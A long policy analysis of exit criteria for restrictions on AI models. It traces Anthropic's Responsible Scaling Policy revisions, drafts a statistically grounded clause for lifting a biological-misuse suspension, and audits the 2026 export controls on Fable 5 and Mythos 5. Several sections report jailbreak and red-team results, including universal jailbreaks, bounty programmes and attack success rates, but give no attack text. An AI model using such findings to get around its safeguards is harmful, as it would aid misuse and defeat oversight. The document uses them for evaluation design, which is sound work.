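Anthropic's policy began in September 2023 with a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. By 2025, version 2.2 had turned this into a sequence for a model that needed the third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, before Anthropic had them ready:

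1. The two officers could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
2. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was the risk of theft.
3. Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable until it had implemented the ASL-3 security standard "and established it is sufficient for the model".

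The last step contained an exit criterion with some substance, because the policy listed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The next level, ASL-4, was largely undefined, so a pause there would have had a trigger but almost no criteria for ending it.

Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its announcement added that governments had been slow to act and that the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic had considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

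Anthropic replaced the commitment with three things. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. And it promises to delay development in two situations that depend on what its competitors are doing.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn more public scrutiny than a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies deployment anyway. They also expect other companies to cite the change when weakening their own policies. But they became more positive about the new version as they studied it, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause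 and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could seriously harm the company.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself, and Williams and Freund reply that many people did and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

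The collective action problem is real, but it supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. The company could have kept the pause, listed the conduct by rivals that would suspend it, and appointed someone independent to confirm that the conduct had occurred. The timing is also a reason for suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks later, the new version removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, along with the promise of a formal safety argument at the lower level. In fairness, Anthropic had just published a report on its newest model's sabotage risk that covered much of the same ground.

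Four more versions followed in less than five months, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Changes that affect decisions and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Rewords the research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
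| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Rewords the research threshold again; limits fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

Version 3.2 gave outsiders more power, so not every revision was a retreat. Still, anyone tracking the research threshold had to follow three definitions of it between February and July.

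Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is low, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, so version 3.4 did not require a pause. But the company was less sure than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes its admission that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic had no plans to release the stronger of the models it assessed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, credits the company with disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself.

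METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published its review on 5 November, about 16 weeks after 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but said this assessment was uncertain.

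Meeting the threshold did not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop. At the end of November, Amodei announced what he called voluntary and unilateral steps. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. "Keep up" is a criterion about safeguards, and an outsider would need to know which measures it covers and what standard they must meet before judging whether the pause should end.

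*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This is some evidence against the claim that a company can't afford to pause alone, but one day's trading proves little, and a six-week delay costs far less than an open-ended one.

### Clauses that depend on a rival

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government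 to regulate.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

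The argument for these clauses is that attackers will use the least protected model. If a poorly protected model is freely available, stricter filters on other models inconvenience customers and prevent little harm. A careful company may also lose revenue and influence it could have used to raise standards.

But each company can reason this way in turn. In a hypothetical case, three developers have safeguards that stop 99% of determined attackers, and a fourth enters the market with safeguards that stop 90%. A group that tries all four models has about a 13% chance of getting through at least one, if its attempts are independent. If the other three developers then relax to 90%, the group's chance rises to about 34%, although each company could say that a weak model was already on the market. If the fourth developer later improves its safeguards or withdraws its model, the clauses don't require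 the other three to return to 99%.

Williams and Freund explain that before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged. It now starts from weaker safeguards and commits to more if its rivals have strong protections or if it has a clear lead. The first condition requires strong evidence that all competitors with comparably advanced models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, so the commitment doesn't apply if even one of them can't. Under the second, Anthropic commits to a delay, which can end when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A restriction with that exit can end because a competitor has caught up, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

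One clause in the new policy could strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

A drafter who accepts a competitor clause can limit the ratchet. The clause should require an independent body to confirm the rival's failure, set a minimum level of safeguards, and expire after 90 days unless that body confirms the failure again. If the clause expires, the old safeguards return automatically. These limits make the clause less useful to a company facing a fast-moving rival, but that is a reasonable trade-off if the feared harm is grave.

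### Rules for changing the criterion

The party under a restriction should not be able to change the exit criterion without warning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish the new text before a change took effect. Since version 3.0, the company may publish it on the day the change takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. In both versions, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto them.

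A rule that covers notice, reasons and pending cases might read:

> A change to this criterion takes effect 60 days after the agency publishes the new text and the reasons and evidence for it. The old text still governs any restriction already in force, unless an independent panel finds that the old test cannot detect the danger it was written for. For 12 months after any change, the agency reports the result under both texts.

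The protection for restrictions in force matters most when a threshold is close. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its research threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reports that the company also warned it might rewrite the policy. A rewrite may be justified, but a company that changes a threshold just before crossing it can't expect outsiders to take its reasons on trust.

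Reporting whether a model passes under both the old and new criteria is an easy way to tell whether an amendment corrects the criteria or weakens them. If the model passes under both, the amendment made no difference to that decision. If it passes only under the new criteria, everyone can see that the release depends on the amendment and can examine the reasons for it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report in 2026 whether each new model met the research threshold the company had removed in February.

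Two existing practices come close. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR (2026) then published its original review beside an updated one, explained the differences and recommended the original. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of past goals beside their outcomes. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. Anthropic reported meeting it in October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic assessed its own result, but readers can at least compare that result with the original goal.

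The argument against strict amendment rules is that they can keep bad criteria in force. A leaked test could let a dangerous model pass during the 60 days, and a badly worded threshold could restrict a harmless one. Anthropic's July rewording may have corrected a flaw of this kind, since the company had found a case that the earlier text did not settle.

The panel's exception covers tests that can't detect the danger. A drafter could also let the agency tighten a criterion immediately when it has evidence of an immediate threat, while any loosening waits the full 60 days. An emergency change, like an extension for an untested danger, should lapse after 90 days unless the panel confirms it, and the agency should not be able to renew it on the same evidence.

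## A worked clause with sample sizes and error rates

Suppose a regulator has suspended a chat model because it gave people usable help with biological weapons, and the order reads "suspended until adequate safeguards are in place". The developer runs the model on its own servers and wants to release it to the public again behind a new filter. To replace "adequate", the drafter has to decide what counts as a failure and how much failure-free testing is enough.

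### What counts as a failure

The safeguards fail when a dangerous request gets a usable answer, so the clause must define both "dangerous" and "usable".

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one way to define "dangerous". It describes 542 prompts that PhD-level experts wrote and sorted into three tiers: topics SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers only, and biology that should be open to everyone. A clause can treat only the top tier as dangerous. "Dangerous" is harder to define in cybersecurity, where, as Anthropic points out, professionals do high-risk work such as penetration testing every day.

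To define "usable", the drafter can borrow a rule from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's newer filters. Under that rule, an answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the marks the model would earn without safeguards.

### How many requests

A trial is one request and its graded response, and we assume for now that trials are independent. If the safeguards fail on a share p of dangerous requests, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is 2.95%. It takes 299 such trials to get the bound below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same two sample sizes.

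A bound of 1% means that a system failing 1% of the time would produce such a clean result only one time in 20. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

The clause should name the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI models. The usual textbook approximation gives a margin of error of zero after any test with no failures, even one with ten trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

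A rule can also allow some failures if it requires more trials. Each row below keeps the bound under 1%, and the last four columns give the chance that a system passes.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 0.5% | Fails 0.2% | Fails 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
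| 3 | 773 | 5% | 46% | 93% | 99% |

All the tests in the table have the same risk of wrongful release, but their risk of wrongful retention varies. If the regulator considers a failure rate of 0.2% acceptable, the 299-trial test will keep 45% of systems with that rate restricted, and the 473-trial test will keep 24%. Running 174 more requests is a small burden compared with a needless suspension. Allowing three failures would be fairer still, but few regulators would want to justify releasing a model that had just given usable weapons advice three times.

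The 5% standard has no special mathematical justification. Kaur instead derives a standard from how much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay. If an unsafe release is 100 times worse, and the regulator initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, the developer needs 915 clean trials.

A 1% limit is hard to meet if the requests include jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that jailbreak attacks broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. A system that fails 1.4% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing the 473-trial test. Safeguards would presumably fail less often on plain requests, so the mix of plain and jailbroken requests could decide the result.

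### Retests and early stopping

A system with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing the test on each attempt. If the developer may try five times, the chance of at least one pass is about 23%, and with 20 attempts it is 64%.

Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose the laboratory stops after 299 trials if it has seen no failures, but continues to 473 if it has seen one. Either test alone would pass a system with a 1% failure rate 5% of the time, but the combination passes it 7.6% of the time. The clause therefore has to fix the number of trials before testing starts.

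### Ten versions of the same request

A laboratory short of experts might write 48 requests and reword each in ten ways. But a filter that blocks one version of a request will probably block the others, so the test provides much less information than 480 separate requests would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work published in 1965. If each request has m versions and their results have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the m versions go from counting as m separate trials to counting as one. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 299-trial test needs about 1,645 trials and the 473-trial test about 2,600.

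Losses of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258. Its 2,400 trials were equivalent to only 407 independent ones, too few for the 473-trial test.

Kaur warns that the design effect is only a first approximation here. Under a fuller model with the same average failure rate and the same correlation of 0.5, the zero-failure test needs about 1,030 trials instead of 1,645. Other assumptions about how failures cluster give other answers. The drafter can avoid most of the problem by requiring separate requests and having the laboratory ask each one once, in a randomly chosen version.

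*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusals vary with random settings, and that a single response misclassified about 7.5% of prompts for one small model. Asking only once would therefore be a serious fault in a test of particular requests, but an average over hundreds of requests is still unbiased, provided the laboratory uses the settings that customers get.

Requests by the same author can also be similar. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that a benchmark drawn from two to ten sources has too few to measure this similarity reliably, and that small pilot studies help little. It is simpler to cap the number of requests per author and add some spare trials.

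Grading adds its own error. If graders miss a fifth of usable answers, a system that fails 1% of the time will pass the 473-trial test 11% of the time instead of 5%. Asking one AI model to grade each answer repeatedly won't fix this. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found, on one benchmark, that ten ratings by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Human experts should therefore read every response that is not a plain refusal.

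### What a determined attacker finds

Suppose one jailbreak always works, but only one in 100,000 of the laboratory's possible requests would use it. The system will almost always pass the 473-trial test, even though anyone who knows the jailbreak can defeat it. Random trials estimate an average over the requests the laboratory chose, so they can easily miss a rare exception that an attacker would search for. Kaur argues formally that a clean test result can't establish a limit on harm in real use unless something links the test requests to the real ones.

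In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 2.8% of attempts broke a model's safeguards, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Participants could choose from 26 models and keep trying.

The clause therefore needs a second condition, based on red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards. This condition can't require that no jailbreak exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system the institute had tested. The effort required did change, from 10 minutes of an expert's time for one system to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

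Effort is hard to measure, as shown by the 3,000-hour exercise that Finke recounts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000. They estimated the hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. One apparent success came from a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Attackers could use such an error too, so testers should attack the whole product.

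Cunningham and colleagues offered testers up to $35,000 for attacks on the newer filters. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got usable answers to more than five of the eight target questions, but no attack got usable answers to all eight.

The researchers call this their strongest result, but the comparison with their previous version is weak. Testers found five such attacks on that version in 569,000 attempts. If the final version were no better, they would still have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the previous version, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools.

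The sample size should also count testers rather than attempts, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning. The condition drafted earlier, that fewer than 1 in 20 trained testers succeed in 40 hours, can then be tested with 59 testers working separately. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is just under 5%. The test takes 2,360 hours in total, which is within the range of the published exercises.

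Testers also need a reason to try hard and to report what they find. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) defined success as one prompt that gets answers to all five questions, in a new chat, without triggering moderation, which two opponents could both check. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement, so a regulator that relies on such a programme should secure its own right to the results.

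A drafter could set a minimum cost of attack instead. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Cost is easier to compare across models, but it falls as attack tools improve, so the figure would need regular revision.

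### A first draft

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Claim to be shown | The safeguards stop people with an undergraduate science education from getting usable help with a biological weapon |
| Measure | The share of dangerous requests that get a usable answer, and the share of red-teamers who get usable answers to all eight target questions |
| Threshold | 95% upper bounds below 1% for requests and 5% for red-teamers |
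| Test method and amount of evidence | 473 requests with at most one failure; 59 red-teamers working 40 hours each, with no success |
| Who tests and who decides | An independent laboratory tests, and the regulator decides |
| Deadline and default | 90 days; the suspension continues if nobody decides |
| Reimposing or changing | A confirmed failure restores the suspension; changes need 60 days' notice |

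This is already checkable in most respects, but the developer and opponents of release could each exploit it. The regulator may also have reasons to favour either side.

| Who | How they could exploit the draft | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reapply until the system passes by luck | Make each new attempt larger |
| Developer | Withdraw when early results look bad | Count every test that starts as an attempt |
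| Developer | Pass with a filter that blocks nearly all biology, then loosen it | Require answers to harmless questions, and keep testing after release |
| Developer | Waste the red-teamers' hours by closing their accounts | Let them open replacement accounts, as attackers would |
| Regulator | Fail a system with mostly jailbroken requests, or pass it with mostly plain ones | Fix the mix at half and half |
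| Regulator | Help a favoured developer with questions its model couldn't answer anyway | Use only requests that the model answers without safeguards |
| Regulator | Call the application incomplete, or let the deadline pass | Limit the time for objections, and pass late decisions to a panel |
| Opponent of release | Leak the requests so that the test is void | Keep a reserve set |
| Opponent of release | Report a stream of weak "failures" after release | Require the laboratory to reproduce each one |

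The check on harmless questions has a precedent in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), whose index scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The minimum answer rate needs to be set carefully, because even current products wrongly refuse some borderline questions. In SecureBio's tracking, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November. A clause with a high minimum should therefore use ordinary university questions. The jump also shows that the same model can respond differently from one day to the next, so testing has to continue after release.

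Testing the model without safeguards is practical too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes access to an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. The testers received access on 26 October and reported a weakness in one configuration. They received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November. Sixty days should therefore be enough for a larger test that includes red-teaming.

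### The finished clause

> 1. The suspension ends when an independent laboratory has shown that the public product's safeguards stop people with an undergraduate science education from getting usable help with a biological weapon. An answer is usable if it earns at least half the marks that the same model earns without safeguards. Two experts grade each answer under the published rules, and a third settles disagreements.
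>
> 2. The laboratory measures the share of dangerous requests, as defined in Annex A, that get a usable answer. It also measures the share of red-teamers who get usable answers to all eight questions in Annex B.
>
> 3. The exact 95% upper confidence bound must be below 1% for requests and below 5% for red-teamers. The product must also answer at least 80% of 300 ordinary university biology questions correctly.
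>
> 4. The laboratory puts 600 unpublished requests to the product, once each, and at most one may get a usable answer. At least 60 experts write the requests, none writing more than ten, and 75 requests concern each of the eight steps in Annex A. Half carry a jailbreak that the developer has not seen. Without safeguards, the model must have given a usable answer to every request. Then 100 red-teamers, who have each broken another protected model before, work separately for 40 logged hours. They may use any tools and open replacement accounts. The developer pays $50,000 for each success, and at most one red-teamer may succeed. Before release, the developer must block every method that worked, and the laboratory must confirm this.
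>
> 5. The regulator chooses the laboratory by lot from an accredited list. The laboratory publishes the number of trials and failures. The regulator must end the suspension if the product meets points 3 and 4, but may extend it once, for up to 90 days, because of a danger that the test did not cover. It must publish its reasons.
>
> 6. The regulator has 10 days to list anything missing from an application. The laboratory reports within 60 days after that, and the regulator decides within a further 21. If the regulator misses that deadline, the panel in Annex C has 30 days to decide on the same evidence. The suspension continues until the regulator or the panel decides, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision. If requests leak, the laboratory replaces them within 14 days from a reserve of 300.
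>
> 7. Every test that starts counts as an attempt. Each further attempt uses 100 more requests and 30 more red-teamers than the last, all of them new, and the number of failures allowed stays the same. After release, the laboratory puts 100 new requests to the product every month. Three usable answers in a month, or a jailbreak that the laboratory reproduces on all eight questions, restore the suspension for 14 days, after which it lapses unless the panel confirms it. New model weights or weaker filters void the result. A change to this clause takes effect 60 days after publication and does not apply to a suspension already in force, unless the panel finds that the test cannot detect the danger.

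The increase from 473 requests to 600 allows for some similarity between requests by the same author. If each author writes ten requests and the correlation between them is 0.03, the 600 are equivalent to about 473 independent requests. If there is no correlation, a system that fails on 1% of requests has a 1.7% chance of passing that part of the test on the first attempt. Because each attempt is larger than the last, its chance of ever passing stays below 3%, however many times the developer tries. A system that 5% of red-teamers could break has a 3.7% chance of passing the red-team part on the first attempt and about a 5% chance of ever passing it.

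The drawback of this clause is that it would often keep the restriction on an acceptable system. Suppose such a system fails on 0.2% of requests and 1% of red-teamers could break it. It has about a 49% chance of passing both parts at the first attempt, and 77% within three. A system twice as good on both measures would pass at the first attempt about 80% of the time, so the developer has a reason to build in a margin. A regulator that finds these odds too harsh can allow a second failure in each part and add more trials.

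The monthly check of 100 requests is likely to detect only large increases in the failure rate. If the rate rose to 5%, each check would have an 88% chance of restoring the suspension, but if it rose to 1%, the chance would be only about 8%. If the rate stayed at 0.2%, the checks would suspend the system needlessly in about 1% of years.

The red-teaming takes 4,000 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, it would cost $600,000 plus any rewards, a small fraction of the cost of a pivotal drug trial. Finding 100 qualified people may be harder than paying them, and recruiting 30 new people plus a different 100 for a second attempt could exhaust the supply.

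The choice of red-teamers also limits what a pass shows. The UK institute's experts would probably break any current product in well under 40 hours, so a pool of only such experts would keep the suspension in force indefinitely. Ordinary bounty hunters fairly represent the attackers named in point 1, but not a state laboratory.

Even the most advanced products might not pass today. If half the requests used jailbreaks as effective as Gray Swan's biological ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra refused all the rest, it would fail on about 1.5% of requests and would almost certainly stay suspended. A regulator could raise the limit to 3%, but it would then have to defend the extra risk in public.

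## Judging whether an exit was justified: two restrictions lifted in 2026

Two prominent AI restrictions that ended in 2026 had no clause of this kind. The US government withdrew export controls on two Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and on 3 September released GPT-6 Astra, whose development it had slowed. An outsider can still audit both decisions by putting what the parties wrote in date order.

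### How to audit an exit

1. Collect what the parties had written before the restriction began, such as a statute or a company policy.
2. Collect the conditions they added while the restriction was in force.
3. Collect the reasons and evidence they gave for ending it.
4. Check whether each reason matches a condition from the first two sets of documents.
5. For every number in the evidence, look for a pass mark with an earlier date.
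6. Fill in the seven parts of an exit criterion, using only texts that predate the decision.

The dates matter because someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the decision. A condition added during the restriction deserves some credit if its author wrote it before the decisive test, but less than a condition written at the start, because someone adding a condition later already knows roughly what the restricted party can deliver.

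The auditor should also record who made each statement, since a company's account of a regulator's opinion is weaker evidence than the regulator's own report. Saving copies also helps because documents can change. For example, OpenAI amended its system card for Astra on three dates in the month of the release.

An audit can establish whether the decision-maker had shown enough evidence to justify lifting the restriction, but not whether the danger had gone. A poorly supported release may turn out to be harmless, and a period without incidents afterwards is only weak evidence of safety. If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the danger remains, and a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident within six months, six months without one lowers the probability of danger to 47%.

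### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the letter required a licence before any foreign national could have access, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

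Lutnick said he feared diversion, the export-control term for a product reaching a forbidden user. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the users he had in mind were military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The event that led to his letter was narrower. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

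Very little was put in writing before the letter. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Neither the order nor the reported approval specified when the government would withdraw a model or let it return.

Export law did not fill the gap. According to Mayer Brown, the department's claim of authority over an AI model, and over remote access to one, is novel. Three of the department's own advisory opinions had treated remote access to software as not an export. A company can normally meet a licence requirement by obtaining a licence, but licensing suits a shipment to a named buyer better than a chat service open to the public worldwide.

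The first conditions visible to outsiders came two weeks into the restriction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use it. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives three reasons from his second letter. Talks had "yielded significant progress", Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place.

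So the restriction was lifted first for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. That is consistent with a fear of diversion, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. Anyone with the annex could also check whether an organisation was on it. But Anthropic couldn't tell from a list of approved recipients what would end the restriction on Fable 5, whose users nobody could list.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence is "no longer required". In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The word "now" implies that something had changed since 12 June, and the most likely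 change is a new filter.

The legal controls ended before Anthropic had fully restored access, which an auditor who read only the withdrawal letter would have missed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. But when the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about access for other partners in the US and abroad.

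### What "over 99%" covers

The widely repeated block rate comes from Anthropic's announcement of 30 June. The company wrote that a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

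Neither Anthropic nor the government had published a pass mark, so 95% might have been enough, or 99.9% might have been too low. Anthropic also does not say how many trials its rate is based on. Even a perfect score in 100 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

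More seriously, the figure shows that Anthropic had dealt with the trigger, but not that the risk of diversion, which was the stated fear, had fallen. A foreign intelligence service has the time and staff to look for other techniques, and a filter's performance against the technique it was trained on is weak evidence that it would block others.

Anthropic says the government tested more than the one technique. By its account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is CAISI's opinion as reported by Anthropic, which gives no failure rate. If CAISI also thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic's wording seems to imply, the new filter can't have been the main reason the models became safe enough to release.

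Anthropic's best evidence concerns the original finding. It reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, a foreign service could have gotten anything it gained from this technique elsewhere. This evidence is far more relevant to diversion than the block rate is.

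According to Anthropic, the danger the government acted on was absent from the start, so the 18 days of the restriction were wrongful retention. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company's position in an open letter on 14 June, before anyone had announced a repair. But Anthropic chose the models for the comparison and stood to gain a great deal from the result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers elicited.

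Commerce could have used an exit criterion that required evidence that an intelligence officer with an ordinary account would get no more help with attacks from Fable 5 than other public models already gave. CAISI could have tested this with 300 variations of Amazon's technique and 300 of its own attacks on the model. If neither set had produced an answer beyond that baseline, the upper bound on each failure rate would have been just under 1%. Testers had more than two weeks, which was probably enough time for that many tests.

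### Safety, leverage or both

The government says it assessed a risk and later found the risk acceptable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that a representative asked him about claims that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny them, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

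Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. Export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter informing one company of a new requirement does not need their approval. The same secretary could therefore impose the restriction and judge whether to lift it without any other department having to agree with the reasons. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, whereas Lutnick had attributed the evaluation of diversion risk to BIS. Both may be right, if CAISI tested the models and BIS considered who might obtain them, but an outsider can't tell which office had to be satisfied.

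Anthropic called the outcome a constructive resolution but maintained that the finding was minor. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It argued on 12 June that the order did not fit that description.

Critics suspected the order had another purpose. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) records speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, and notes that Commerce could end it by publishing the threat and the steps that would remove that threat.

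Members of Congress raised related objections. On 18 June, while the models were still offline, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, questioned the new use of export powers. At the later hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

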